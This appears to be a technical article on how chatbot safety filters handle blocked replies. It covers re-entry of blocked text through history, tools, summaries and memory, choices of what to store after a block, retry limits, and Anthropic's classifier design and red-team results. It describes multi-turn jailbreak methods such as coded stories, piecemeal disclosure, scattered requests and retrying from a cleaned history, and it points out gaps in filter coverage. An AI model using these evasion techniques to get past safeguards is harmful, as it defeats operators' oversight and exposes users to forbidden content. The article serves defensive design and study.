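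If the client stores the conversation, the server can sign each reply after screening it. The server computes a short code from the text and a secret key, and sends the code with the reply. When the client sends the reply back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the request if the two differ. The code should also cover everything before the reply, or someone could assemble a misleading history from genuine replies to different conversations. Computing the codes takes very little computation, but any edit to an early message, even a legitimate one, invalidates the codes on all later replies. A valid code also shows only that the reply passed the filter, so the server will still accept a harmful reply that the filter missed.

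A server can instead rescreen the whole history on each call, which works no matter who wrote the text. This also lets an improved filter catch replies that an older version passed. However, the number of checks grows with the square of the conversation's length. Over 20 turns, screening each new reply once takes 20 checks, while rescreening every reply on every turn takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. The server can avoid most of these by storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each text it has passed and checking only text whose hash isn't stored. Anthropic keeps a similar record to route requests. After a second model has taken over a conversation, the company stores a hash of the conversation for about an hour, without the messages themselves, so that it can send later requests to the same model.

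An operator that only needs to protect its application from its users can usually rely on server-held history. Signing and rescreening are more useful to a provider, because its customers control what they send.

### Other routes back into the context window

Even a history that nobody has tampered with is only one of the places from which the model's earlier output can return.

| Route | What returns | What covers it |
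|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The working that the model wrote before its reply | Removing it together with the blocked reply |
| Tool calls and results | Text that the model sent to a tool or that a tool read back | Screening calls before they run and results before the model reads them |
| Automatic summaries | A paraphrase of earlier replies | Summarising the filtered history, then screening the summary |
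| Long-term memory | Notes saved for later conversations | Screening each note before saving it, and recording which reply it came from |
| Pasted text | Earlier output inside a user message | Screening user messages |

A filter has the least time to act when the model uses tools. An agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools, may make many calls before it writes anything for the user. In a sample loop from Anthropic, the application adds each response and each tool result to the message list and immediately calls the model again. A filter that checks only the final reply therefore runs after all the intermediate text has re-entered the context. For example, an agent might write a passage to a file and read it back three steps later, labelled as a tool result. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. With these, the model can go through ten rounds in a single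 request by default, and the application cannot screen anything between rounds.

Microsoft lets developers on its Foundry platform scan text at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are a preview feature for agents and work only if the developer sets them up. An agent's filter settings replace those of the model underneath it, so a developer could put a strict filter on the model, give the agent a filter that covers only input and output, and leave all the tool traffic unscanned. Summaries and memory have no scanning points of their own, so they are scanned only if their text passes through one of the four.

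A summary can put the substance of a blocked reply back into the context in new words if the program that writes it reads the complete log of the conversation instead of the filtered history. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's summarising service can also prepare a summary in the background while an agent keeps working. If the application blocks a reply after the summary has begun, the summary may still contain it.

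Starting a new chat normally clears the history, but a memory entry saved from a blocked reply would remain, and the filter would have no record in the new conversation of where the entry came from. An application that stores the source of each memory entry can delete the entry when it blocks the reply it came from.

A re-entry filter doesn't check user messages, so it misses any reply that a user pastes back into the conversation. The pasted reply may have much the same effect as the original, since moving the replies into a user message barely changed the results in the two small Llama 3 models. Screening user messages helps, but that filter has to distinguish users who quote a harmful passage to complain about it from users who are asking for more. Holding whole replies until they have been checked also helps, because users can't copy a blocked reply they never saw.

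### Reasoning text and edits to earlier turns

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and applications send that reasoning back on later turns. If the application replaces only the visible reply, the model's context may still contain its plan for the blocked answer. Applications that use Claude can't screen the reasoning themselves, because Anthropic returns it in encrypted "thinking blocks". The practical fix is to remove the thinking block along with the reply.

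Anthropic has tightened the rules on what applications may change around thinking blocks. Its *Understanding the context window* described the system in August 2025, when a signature verified that a thinking block was genuine and a modified block caused an error. The 2026 rule also requires everything before the block to stay the same, including the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages. It applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

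The rule's main purpose is to prevent distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's output to train another. Someone could get Claude to print the encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. The rule doesn't prove that a history is authentic, since it checks only thinking blocks, and a developer can send a conversation without any.

A filter that finishes before the next turn doesn't conflict with the rule. Tool use needs slightly more care, because Anthropic advises developers to send the reasoning back intact while a tool call is waiting for its result. An application that blocks a tool call should therefore abandon the whole turn instead of editing part of it.

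Removing a reply later takes more work. If a review after turn 5 finds that the reply at turn 2 broke the policy, replacing that reply makes the next request fail, because the model produced its reasoning on turns 3 to 5 with the original reply in view. The application can ask the service to drop the affected thinking blocks, but according to Anthropic it must repeat this setting on every request for the rest of the session. It can also condense the conversation into a single summary and start again without any old reasoning. Server-side removal of old content doesn't trigger the error, but the options that Anthropic describes clear tool results and reasoning, not a particular reply.

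Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap, because the model may then write many more tokens. Its work can also get worse. In an engineering post, Anthropic describes a bug in its coding agent, Claude Code, that kept discarding earlier reasoning. The agent remembered less and less about why it was taking each action, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A single removal should do less damage than this repeated loss.

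For a re-entry filter, some of this loss is desirable. Reasoning that the model wrote after reading a harmful reply may repeat or build on it, so that reasoning would be worth removing even if the rule allowed it to stay. The visible replies from turns 3 to 5 may also build on the harmful reply, but the service doesn't drop them, so the application has to screen them again.

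## What to leave in the history after a reply is blocked

After a filter blocks a reply, the application can delete the reply, delete the user's message too, replace the reply with a refusal or a safe rewrite, clear the conversation, or hand the request to another model.

The homework tutor example shows how these choices differ. A student says that minus signs inside brackets confuse her, and the tutor explains them with an example. She then asks how to solve exercise 5, 3(x − 2) = x + 2. The tutor writes out the full solution, ending in x = 4, and the filter blocks it because the operator forbids full solutions. The student tries the exercise herself and writes, "I've multiplied out the bracket. What next?" The operator would be happy for the tutor to answer with a hint, such as collecting the x terms on one side.

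### Deleting the reply or the whole exchange

If the application deletes only the reply, all of the student's messages stay in the history. The model reads the explanation of minus signs, the request to solve exercise 5 and then the question about the next step. Because the request now looks unanswered, the model may respond to both messages at once and write out the full solution again, which the filter then has to block a second time. Deleting only the reply can also cause a formatting error, because the chat templates of some open models reject two user messages in a row.

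Deleting the student's message as well removes the unanswered request, but also the equation. The model then reads the explanation of minus signs followed by "What next?", so it will probably ask which exercise she means or carry on with its own earlier example. Pasting one equation again is a small nuisance, but it is more of a nuisance to paste a long document again or retype a careful description of a problem. The application could instead rephrase the message as "I'm working on exercise 5, 3(x − 2) = x + 2", which keeps the facts and drops the request, but it would need a reliable way to write that sentence.

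Deleting the exchange also helps an attacker, who may have used several earlier exchanges to prepare for the blocked request. If the application removes only the failed exchange, that preparation stays in the history, and the attacker can try another wording from the same position. The automated Crescendo attacker in the Llama 3 experiments could go back this way, and an application that deletes failed exchanges gives every user the same ability.

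### Storing a refusal or a safe rewrite

In place of the blocked reply, the application could store "I can't give full solutions to set exercises, but I can help with one step at a time." The model then reads an orderly conversation that still contains the equation and will most likely give the hint, so the student loses only the blocked solution.

The wording of the refusal left in the history matters a lot, because a bare "I can't help with that" may lead the model to treat exercise 5 as off limits and refuse the hint too. Since the model didn't write the refusal, it may also invent a reason if the student asks for one.

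A safe rewrite replaces the solution with an acceptable reply, such as "Start by multiplying out the bracket." D-Judge, a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, takes this approach. The student gets a useful answer straight away, and the model reads a conversation in which it gave a hint.

A program that rewrites a blocked reply usually works from the forbidden text and can carry some of it over, for instance by mentioning that the answer should be 4. The filter therefore has to check the rewrite too, which adds to the wait. The rewrite also leaves a history in which the model went along with the request, so it can act as a precursor reply even when it contains nothing forbidden.

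The safest rewrites are narrow. Amazon's Bedrock can mask a name or an email address and leave the rest of the reply alone, but it offers masking only in its filters for sensitive information, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The same approach would not work on a worked solution, because there is no single word to mask.

The original model can also try again. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, part of the manual for a toolkit for building agents, describes a "retry" option that sends the output back to the model with an instruction, such as to include a source. This gives the model a clear task but returns the rejected text to its context. With a re-entry filter, the model would need to write the new reply without seeing the old draft, or the system would at least need to remove the draft before the next turn.

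### Clearing the conversation or changing the model

If the application clears the conversation, the model receives only "I've multiplied out the bracket. What next?", without the exercise or the student's remark about minus signs. The model's lack of context will confuse her if the old messages are still on her screen.

Clearing the history is the only one of the six choices that also removes earlier precursor replies, so it is the most effective against a conversation that has been moving toward a jailbreak for some time. The protection may not last. Wei, Lee and Erichson found that an attacker can often restore that progress by resending some of the earlier messages.

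Ordinary users have more to lose if the history is discarded after a block. *Blocked messages (BeforeSubmitPrompt hook returns continue: false) are still included in later LLM context/history* is a bug report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. A user set up a filter that blocked messages about basketball, sent a question about the best player, and then wrote "answer the question above". The model answered because the editor had kept the blocked question in the history. Someone on the forum confirmed the bug and suggested starting a new chat after each block. The user objected that this would throw away all the agent's context. They wanted the agent to be given the reason for the block so that it could try something legitimate instead.

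Handing the request to another model leaves the history as it was before the blocked reply. The second model receives the explanation of minus signs and the request for exercise 5, and writes its own answer. If that answer is a hint, the student's follow-up works normally, and the only drawbacks for her are a delay and perhaps a lower-quality answer.

Passing the request to a second model helps only if that model handles it differently. A weaker model is a sensible substitute when the danger is expert knowledge, because it has less of that knowledge to reveal. It doesn't help with exercise 5, which almost any model can solve. The tutor's operator would need a second model that follows the rule more reliably, and would still have to screen its replies. The second model also reads everything an attacker wrote to prepare the first one.

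| Choice | What the model reads before "What next?" | What the student loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reply | Minus signs; the request for exercise 5 | The solution | The model answers the old request again |
| Delete the user's message too | Minus signs | The solution and her equation | An attacker retries from the same position |
| Store a refusal | Minus signs; the request; the refusal | The solution | The model refuses the hint too |
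| Store a safe rewrite | Minus signs; the request; a hint | The solution, though she gets a hint | Forbidden content survives, or the hint acts as a precursor |
| Clear the conversation | Nothing | The solution and all earlier context | The model can't help, and an attacker starts again |
| Use another model | Minus signs; the request; the second model's reply | Some time, possibly some quality | The second model makes the same mistake |

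For a homework tutor, the best default is probably to replace the blocked reply with a specific refusal. This keeps the equation in the history, answers the old request and states what help is available. Clearing the history makes more sense when several earlier replies look suspicious, or when the forbidden content is dangerous enough to justify annoying many ordinary users.

### Anthropic's instructions after a refusal

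When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request or stops a reply, the response has the stop reason "refusal". It usually also includes one of five categories, and for some categories Anthropic charges for the refusal even if the model has produced no output.

| Category | What it covers | Charged without output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous lab methods and other biological harm | Yes |
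| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to print the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

After a refusal, developers must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it or clear the history, probably because the classifier would otherwise find the same text in each new request. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole message list.

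When a reply is blocked under `reasoning_extraction`, the cause is often in the operator's own instructions. For example, a system prompt that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before answering can trigger this category. Clearing the user's messages would leave that instruction in place, so Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead of resetting the conversation.

For most other refusals, Anthropic now also recommends retrying on another Claude model. Unlike a reset, this leaves the history unchanged. Developers can set the `fallbacks` option to "default" to have Anthropic choose a model suited to the refusal category, or they can list up to three models themselves. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. If every model on a developer's list declines, the application receives the last refusal. Claude Haiku 5.5 doesn't support automatic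 fallback on Anthropic's servers, so developers using it have to retry from their own code.

Anthropic sends later requests straight to the second model. This saves money and avoids repeated refusals, but one mistaken refusal can leave a user with a less capable model for much of the conversation.

A fallback can also make a safety test's results harder to interpret. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, supports the same option. With a fallback switched on, a test measures the whole chain of models and safeguards, and a harmful answer may have come from the fallback model.

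Only Anthropic's classifiers trigger the automatic fallback. Server errors don't trigger it, and neither do refusals that the model writes itself, which enter the history as ordinary replies. The homework tutor's full solution wouldn't trigger it either, since no Anthropic policy forbids solving equations. An operator with its own rule has to detect violations and handle the history itself.

### Azure, Bedrock and NeMo Guardrails

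Other vendors mostly return either an error or a fixed message, and this can decide what ends up in the history.

On Azure, an application gets an error if the filter rejects the prompt. The error contains no assistant message to store, so if the application has already added the user's message to the history, that message stays there unanswered, as it does when the application deletes only a reply. If the filter removes part of the reply, the response ends with the reason `content_filter`, and Microsoft tells developers to prepare for incomplete content.

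Microsoft also makes a filter for LangChain, a library for building agents. According to *Use Azure AI Content Safety middleware with LangChain*, developers can have the content filter raise an error or replace the flagged text. In the sample, the replacement reads "Content safety violation detected: SelfHarm (severity: 4)". This gives the model more information than a bare refusal would, but a distressed user who saw it would find it cold. Some of the other checks can annotate the flagged text and let it through, which leaves the original in the history.

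When a guardrail (Amazon's name for a filter) blocks a question or reply, Amazon's Bedrock returns a preset message in the assistant role, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. Code that adds every response to the history will therefore store this refusal without needing special handling. The user's message stays too, and by default the guardrail checks all the messages again on the next turn, so one blocked question can cause every later one to be blocked.

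Strands Agents avoids this by overwriting the user's message, by default with "[User input redacted.]" (set in *BedrockGuardrailRedactionConfig*). For the student, this would have the same drawback as deleting her message, because it would also remove the equation. Developers can also have Bedrock check only the newest message. That stops the repeated blocks, but the model still reads the old request.

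Bedrock reports the same stop reason, `guardrail_intervened`, whether it blocks a reply or only masks an email address in one. An application that clears the conversation whenever it receives this stop reason would delete harmless chats. To tell the two cases apart, it has to read the guardrail's detailed trace.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails replaces a rejected reply with a fixed refusal. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, in agents it replaces the model's message with a policy notice that contains no tool calls, which also ends the agent's current run. Developers can write their own notice or choose to receive an error instead.

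Pydantic's toolkit raises an error when a check blocks the final output, so the calling program has to decide what to do. According to the manual, blocking an answer because it quotes a secret key would lose the answer and still leave the key in the message history. If a check replaces a tool call's arguments, the tool receives the new ones but the history keeps the originals.

### Whether a stored refusal leads to more refusals

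A refusal left in the history may make later refusals more likely. GRAF, a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, reports this effect. The clearest direct evidence still comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who saw compliance drop after they inserted a refusal, mostly in models from 2024.

In other situations, models copy patterns from their history. Anthropic warns developers not to add user text after each tool result, because Claude then learns from the conversation to end its turn there and may return an empty reply. A model could plausibly pick up a pattern of refusing in the same way.

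This would help against an attacker but harm a user whom the filter blocked by mistake. There is much less evidence of the harm than of the benefit. The placeholder test by Huang and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because a placeholder is neutral and they didn't count refusals of acceptable requests. Nobody seems to have measured both effects on the same models with the same stored text.

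An example with assumed numbers shows why it matters both how often the model complies with forbidden requests and how often it refuses acceptable ones. Suppose a filter blocks 18 replies that break the policy and 10 that don't, and each of the 28 users then makes one more request of the same kind. With a neutral notice in the history, the model complies with 30% of the forbidden requests and refuses 2% of the acceptable ones. With a stored refusal, it complies with 15% and refuses 12%.

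The stored refusal prevents 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 harmful replies but causes 10 × 0.10 = 1 extra mistaken refusal. The filter also screens the next reply, however. If its recall is 90%, it would have blocked about 2.4 of those 2.7 harmful replies anyway, so the stored refusal keeps only about 0.3 more from reaching users. That reduction may justify an extra mistaken refusal when the subject is dangerous lab methods, but not when it is homework.

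An operator that wants less of this effect can store a neutral notice, such as "The application withheld this reply", which describes the event without showing the model refusing. It could also store a refusal at first and replace it with a neutral notice a few turns later, but on Claude Fable 5.2 that edit would break the rule against changing messages that came before stored reasoning.

### Retrying from a clean history

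Deleting a blocked exchange removes the failed attempt from the model's context. The model, and any filter that reads only the current conversation, will then treat a fifth attempt as if it were the first.

Suppose the model always complies with a forbidden request and the filter has a recall of 90%. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five gets past the filter is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For 20 attempts, it is 88%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a filter that catches one wording will usually catch a close copy, but an attacker can change the wording and needs only one reply to get through.

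Ending the session at the third block limits the attacker to three attempts in this example, which lowers the chance of success to 27%. The limit has to apply to the user's account, or the attacker will open a new chat. Attackers can also create new accounts, so how well the limit works depends partly on how hard it is to create one.

As another deterrent, Anthropic charges for refusals without output in three categories, to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. Every refused request also counts towards the customer's usage limits.

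### Keeping a record outside the model's context

The remedy for free retries is to record each block somewhere the model never reads. The history can then stay clean while the application still knows what happened. In this sketch, `score` is the filter's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a reply breaks the policy:

```
blocks = record.count(account, last_hours=24)
threshold = 0.8 if blocks == 0 else 0.6
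if score(reply) >= threshold:
    reply = notice
    record.add(account, time=now)
    if blocks + 1 >= 5:
        end_session(account)
show(reply)
history.add(reply)
```

After one block, the filter acts on weaker evidence for the next day. After five, the application ends the session. The count of blocked replies shouldn't go into the system prompt, where it could make the model overcautious with ordinary questions. The application can pass it directly to the filter instead. Pydantic's toolkit, for instance, lets a check read user information that the application supplies separately from the prompt.

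Lowering the threshold makes statistical sense if a block predicts further violations. Suppose 2% of all replies break the policy, but 30% of replies to users with a recent block do. A new reply gets a score that is ten times as common among policy-breaking replies as among acceptable ones. For an ordinary user, the probability that the reply breaks the policy is (0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98), or about 17%. For a user with a recent block, the same calculation with 0.30 and 0.70 gives 81%. Blocking the reply would usually be a mistake for the ordinary user, but usually right for the user with a recent block.

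Existing records aren't always suited to this job. Anthropic keeps track of which model took over a conversation by storing a fingerprint of the conversation's text, which won't match if someone starts again with different messages. Microsoft's abuse monitoring on Azure applies to the customer, which is the company that built the application. After confirming abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually lets them explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access if the abuse continues. A few abusive users could therefore put everyone's access at risk. An operator with many users needs to keep its own count for each of them.

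Monitoring that looks only for errors will miss Claude's refusals, so Anthropic advises logging every refusal and every answer from a fallback model as separate events.

### Privacy and fairness

A record of blocks can expose what the filter was supposed to protect. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content can appear as plain text in Bedrock's logs unless the developer turns logging off. The guardrail's trace also contains any masked names or addresses in their original form, so AWS tells developers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it apart from ordinary logs.

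The count in the sketch needs only an account and a time, and the application can delete each entry after a day. Pydantic's own logs similarly never include the text that a redaction removed. Even a record without text can be sensitive, because an entry marked "self-harm" reveals something about a person's health.

If the operator keeps so little, nobody can check whether a block was right. If the student complains that the filter rejected a harmless question, a reviewer with only a time and an account number can't tell whether it did. One compromise is to store the text separately for a few days, give access only to the people who handle complaints, and then delete it. The user may believe the text is already gone, so the operator should disclose that it is kept.

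The fairness objection is harder to answer, because a lower threshold penalizes people whom the filter has already misjudged, and the filter's mistakes aren't spread randomly across users. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a security engineer who asks about malware, may trigger the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason. The 81% in the example is an average over users with a recent block, including attackers, and it could be far too high for the nurse. A system that lowers the threshold after a block treats her second flag as confirmation of the first, though it adds little evidence.

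Operators can reduce the damage by counting only the blocks they have good reason to trust. Anthropic does something similar with billing. As of September 2026, it charges for blocked requests only in the three categories where it measured few false positives. It doesn't charge in the cyber category, so a security engineer doesn't pay when the classifier wrongly blocks a request before the model has written anything. Operators can also let counts expire quickly, have a person review them before suspending an account, and remove mistaken blocks from the count.

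Shared accounts need separate treatment. If a class uses the tutor through one login, five students who each ask for one full solution would end the session for everybody. Some subjects shouldn't count towards ending a session. Someone who has written repeatedly about self-harm may need the conversation to continue, with replies that point to help.

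## Detecting replies that are harmless alone and harmful in sequence

The replies that prepare a jailbreak often break no rule, so a filter that applies the policy correctly won't replace them, and training it to apply the policy more accurately doesn't help. Recall figures can also hide the problem. If the people who label a test set judge each reply by itself, they mark these replies as acceptable, and the filter's score goes up when it lets them through.

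### Three ways for acceptable replies to add up

The homework tutor can go wrong in three ways without writing anything that looks like a full solution.

The meaning of a reply can depend on the conversation. Suppose a student proposes a game in which animals stand for numbers and journeys stand for steps in a solution, and the tutor replies with a short tale about a cat who crosses two rivers. The tale looks like a children's story on its own, but anyone who has read the student's message can read it as the full solution to exercise 5.

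The tutor can also give away a solution over six replies, with one line of working in each. Each line is the sort of hint the operator wants, but by the sixth reply the student has the whole solution.

Finally, a reply can disclose nothing and still change what the model does next. The student says that good teachers hold nothing back, and the tutor answers, "I agree, and I'll always show you everything I know." This reply contains no mathematics, but the tutor may now be more likely to write out a full solution when the student asks for one.

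A filter needs different evidence to catch each of these. To recognise the story, it needs the message that explains the code. To recognise the pieces, it has to add up what the tutor has already given away, perhaps over several conversations. The promise is the hardest to catch because whether it is a precursor reply depends on how this particular model behaves afterwards, and the same promise might have no effect on another model. An experimenter could measure its effect by replacing it and rerunning the rest of the conversation, but a filter in a live application has to predict that effect.

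### Reading the reply together with the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Constitutional Classifiers are language models that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples, using a written "constitution" that sets out what the policy covers.

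In the older system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the model's output. Attackers got past the first by scattering a request through harmless text. They got past the second by having the model write its answer in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. The story about the cat would pass the second classifier for the same reason.

The new design uses a single exchange classifier that reads the prompt before the model answers, then checks the growing reply in batches of tokens, each time with the whole conversation in view. Caching avoids reprocessing the same text. Scattered requests are easier to spot in the reply, because the model often reassembles them as it begins to answer. Anthropic's researchers needed no special training method, since their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the reply too. The system used about 50% more compute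 than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the output.

An application that replaces blocked replies in the history should still give its exchange classifier the originals, as far as its privacy rules allow. The originals are best kept out of the model's context, but they help the classifier interpret what the user asks next.

An exchange classifier may react late even when it sees the full conversation. If it blocks the tutor's sixth line because that line completes the solution, the other five are already on the student's screen and in the history. A re-entry filter that removes only the blocked reply leaves those five in the history. To remove them, the application would have to review the earlier replies after the block, and the classifier's verdict doesn't identify which of them contributed.

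### A cheap first check and a better second one

To reduce computation, Cunningham's team arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads every exchange, and a larger one reads only those that the small one flags. Because a flag from the small classifier leads to a check by the larger one rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the small one.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average, 77% of it in the small classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

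This two-stage design limits recall, because the large classifier never receives the exchanges that the small one passes. If the small classifier escalates 95% of the exchanges that should be blocked and the large one blocks 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their earlier attack tests. A precursor reply that looks like ordinary conversation could still score below that threshold.

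### Probes on the model's activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Like the probe in the Llama 3 experiments, it reuses the model's internal state (its activations), so it doesn't have to read the text itself. At token t it computes

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b, and p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the layers, w contains one learned weight per activation, and b is a learned constant. The product w · ψₜ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The second formula turns the score zₜ into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.

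The probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Single tokens can produce freak scores. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

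z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 6, the average is about −3.4, which gives a 3% probability of harm. The token that scores 6 would give a probability above 99% by itself. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number.

The probe has to score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. This problem affects every filter of unfinished text. Suppose two of the tutor's replies begin, "Let's look at exercise 5 together," and one continues with a hint while the other gives the full solution. If every token counted equally in training, the shared opening would be labeled "harmless" in one example and "harmful" in the other, and the probe would learn to score it at 50%. The probe would then come close to raising an alarm whenever the tutor began to talk about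 an exercise.

The researchers avoided this by weighting each token in proportion to e^z̄, so a token with an average score of −3 gets about 1/400 the weight of one with an average score of 3. The probe can therefore give a low score to the opening of a reply that later breaks the rule, with almost no increase in the training penalty. But in a harmless exchange, any token with a high score dominates the penalty. This discourages false alarms, which matter because a single flag stops the rest of the reply.

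A filter that has to stop harmful content should treat an opening as harmless until later text changes its meaning. Training a probe to do this protects ordinary conversations, but it also trains the probe not to flag the precursor replies in a multi-turn jailbreak, because those replies are the opening.

In the production system, the probe scores all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. Operators who access a model only through a provider's service usually can't read its activations, so this part of the design is available mainly to providers and people who run open models themselves.

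### How strong the red-teaming evidence is

Anthropic red-teamed each version by paying people to attack it. The attackers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

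| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

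The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older pair, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. These calculations treat each discovery as independent, which is a generous assumption because people attacking the same system may try similar ideas.

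The tests also used different guarded models. The researchers argue that this matters little because the classifier is the main source of robustness. That is plausible, but a more capable model may be better at following an attacker's complicated instructions. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. Those changes probably made attacks easier to develop, so the newer systems may be better than the table suggests.

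The time attackers needed points in the same direction, though it comes from even fewer cases. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody found a method that got all eight answers from the production system in over 1,700 hours of combined effort.

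The production system's clean record in its bounty programme is weak evidence about how it would fare against experts with time and automated tools. The two-stage cascade had a clean record in a similar programme, where nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Expert attackers outside that programme still found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

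The production system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic during December 2025. That rate includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much higher and may be lower. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for its original classifiers. But most of that improvement doesn't depend on the new design, because the researchers' reconstruction of the older system refused only 0.073%.

None of these tests varied what the application stored after a block, so they can't show whether re-entry mattered. The results also don't separate single-message attacks from multi-turn ones. They are good evidence that reading a reply in context helps catch harmful content, but they provide little evidence about replies like the tutor's promise.

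### Why most blocked precursors would be mistakes

Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a precursor, and a filter catches 80% of precursors with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million replies there are 100 precursors, and the filter blocks 80 of them. It also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. Only 80 of the 1,080 blocked replies are precursors, or about 7%. In general,

share of blocks that are correct = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

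where the prevalence is the share of all replies that are precursors. Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help:

| Change to the example | Correct blocks per million replies | Mistaken blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| A second check confirms 90% of correct flags and 5% of mistaken ones | 72 | 50 | 59% |
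| One reply in 100 is a precursor | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |

Perfect recall barely changes the result, because almost all the blocks come from the much larger group of acceptable replies. A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Raising the prevalence helps most. An operator can't do this for all traffic, which is a reason to lower the threshold only for accounts with a recent block.

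The false positive rate may also be higher than 0.1% for replies on sensitive subjects. Kavumba and colleagues tested their streaming filter, StreamGuard, on acceptable replies that share much of their wording with harmful ones. The largest version wrongly flagged 4.5% of them, and the smallest 6.3%. The Qwen3Guard filters they tested wrongly flagged between 4.6% and 7.1%. At 4.5%, the filter in the example would make about 45,000 mistaken blocks to catch 80 precursors, though most applications have far fewer difficult replies than this test.

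### What a lower threshold blocks

A filter that blocks at a lower score catches more precursors, but it can also block acceptable replies, because the two can be word-for-word the same.

If 1,000 conversations contain the same explanation of oxidation and one of them later turns into a jailbreak, a filter that reads only the explanation has to give all 1,000 the same score. The most accurate estimate of the risk is 0.1%. To block the jailbreak, the operator has to set the threshold at 0.1% or lower, which also blocks the other 999. A better classifier would have the same problem if it read only the explanation. An exchange classifier can tell the conversations apart, but only where the earlier messages differ.

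A filter that learns to flag the way jailbreaks begin will also flag harmless conversations, especially about history, chemistry and fiction, because attackers tend to open with questions that other people ask in good faith. A student may want to know how an army broke a siege, and a novelist may need a convincing poisoner.

An average false positive rate can hide a higher rate on particular subjects. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A developer whose users are chemists should therefore measure the rate on chemistry questions rather than general chat.

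The best threshold also depends on whose policy the filter enforces. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter with a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The team trained versions of the filter on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that some leaned towards blocking and others towards passing. They labelled an example "controversial" when these versions gave conflicting verdicts. An operator can block controversial text (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode).

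The largest full-text version of the filter had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a set of user prompts. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scored higher in loose mode (81.3) than in strict mode (68.8). The filter was the same in both tests, but the people who labelled the two sets used different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

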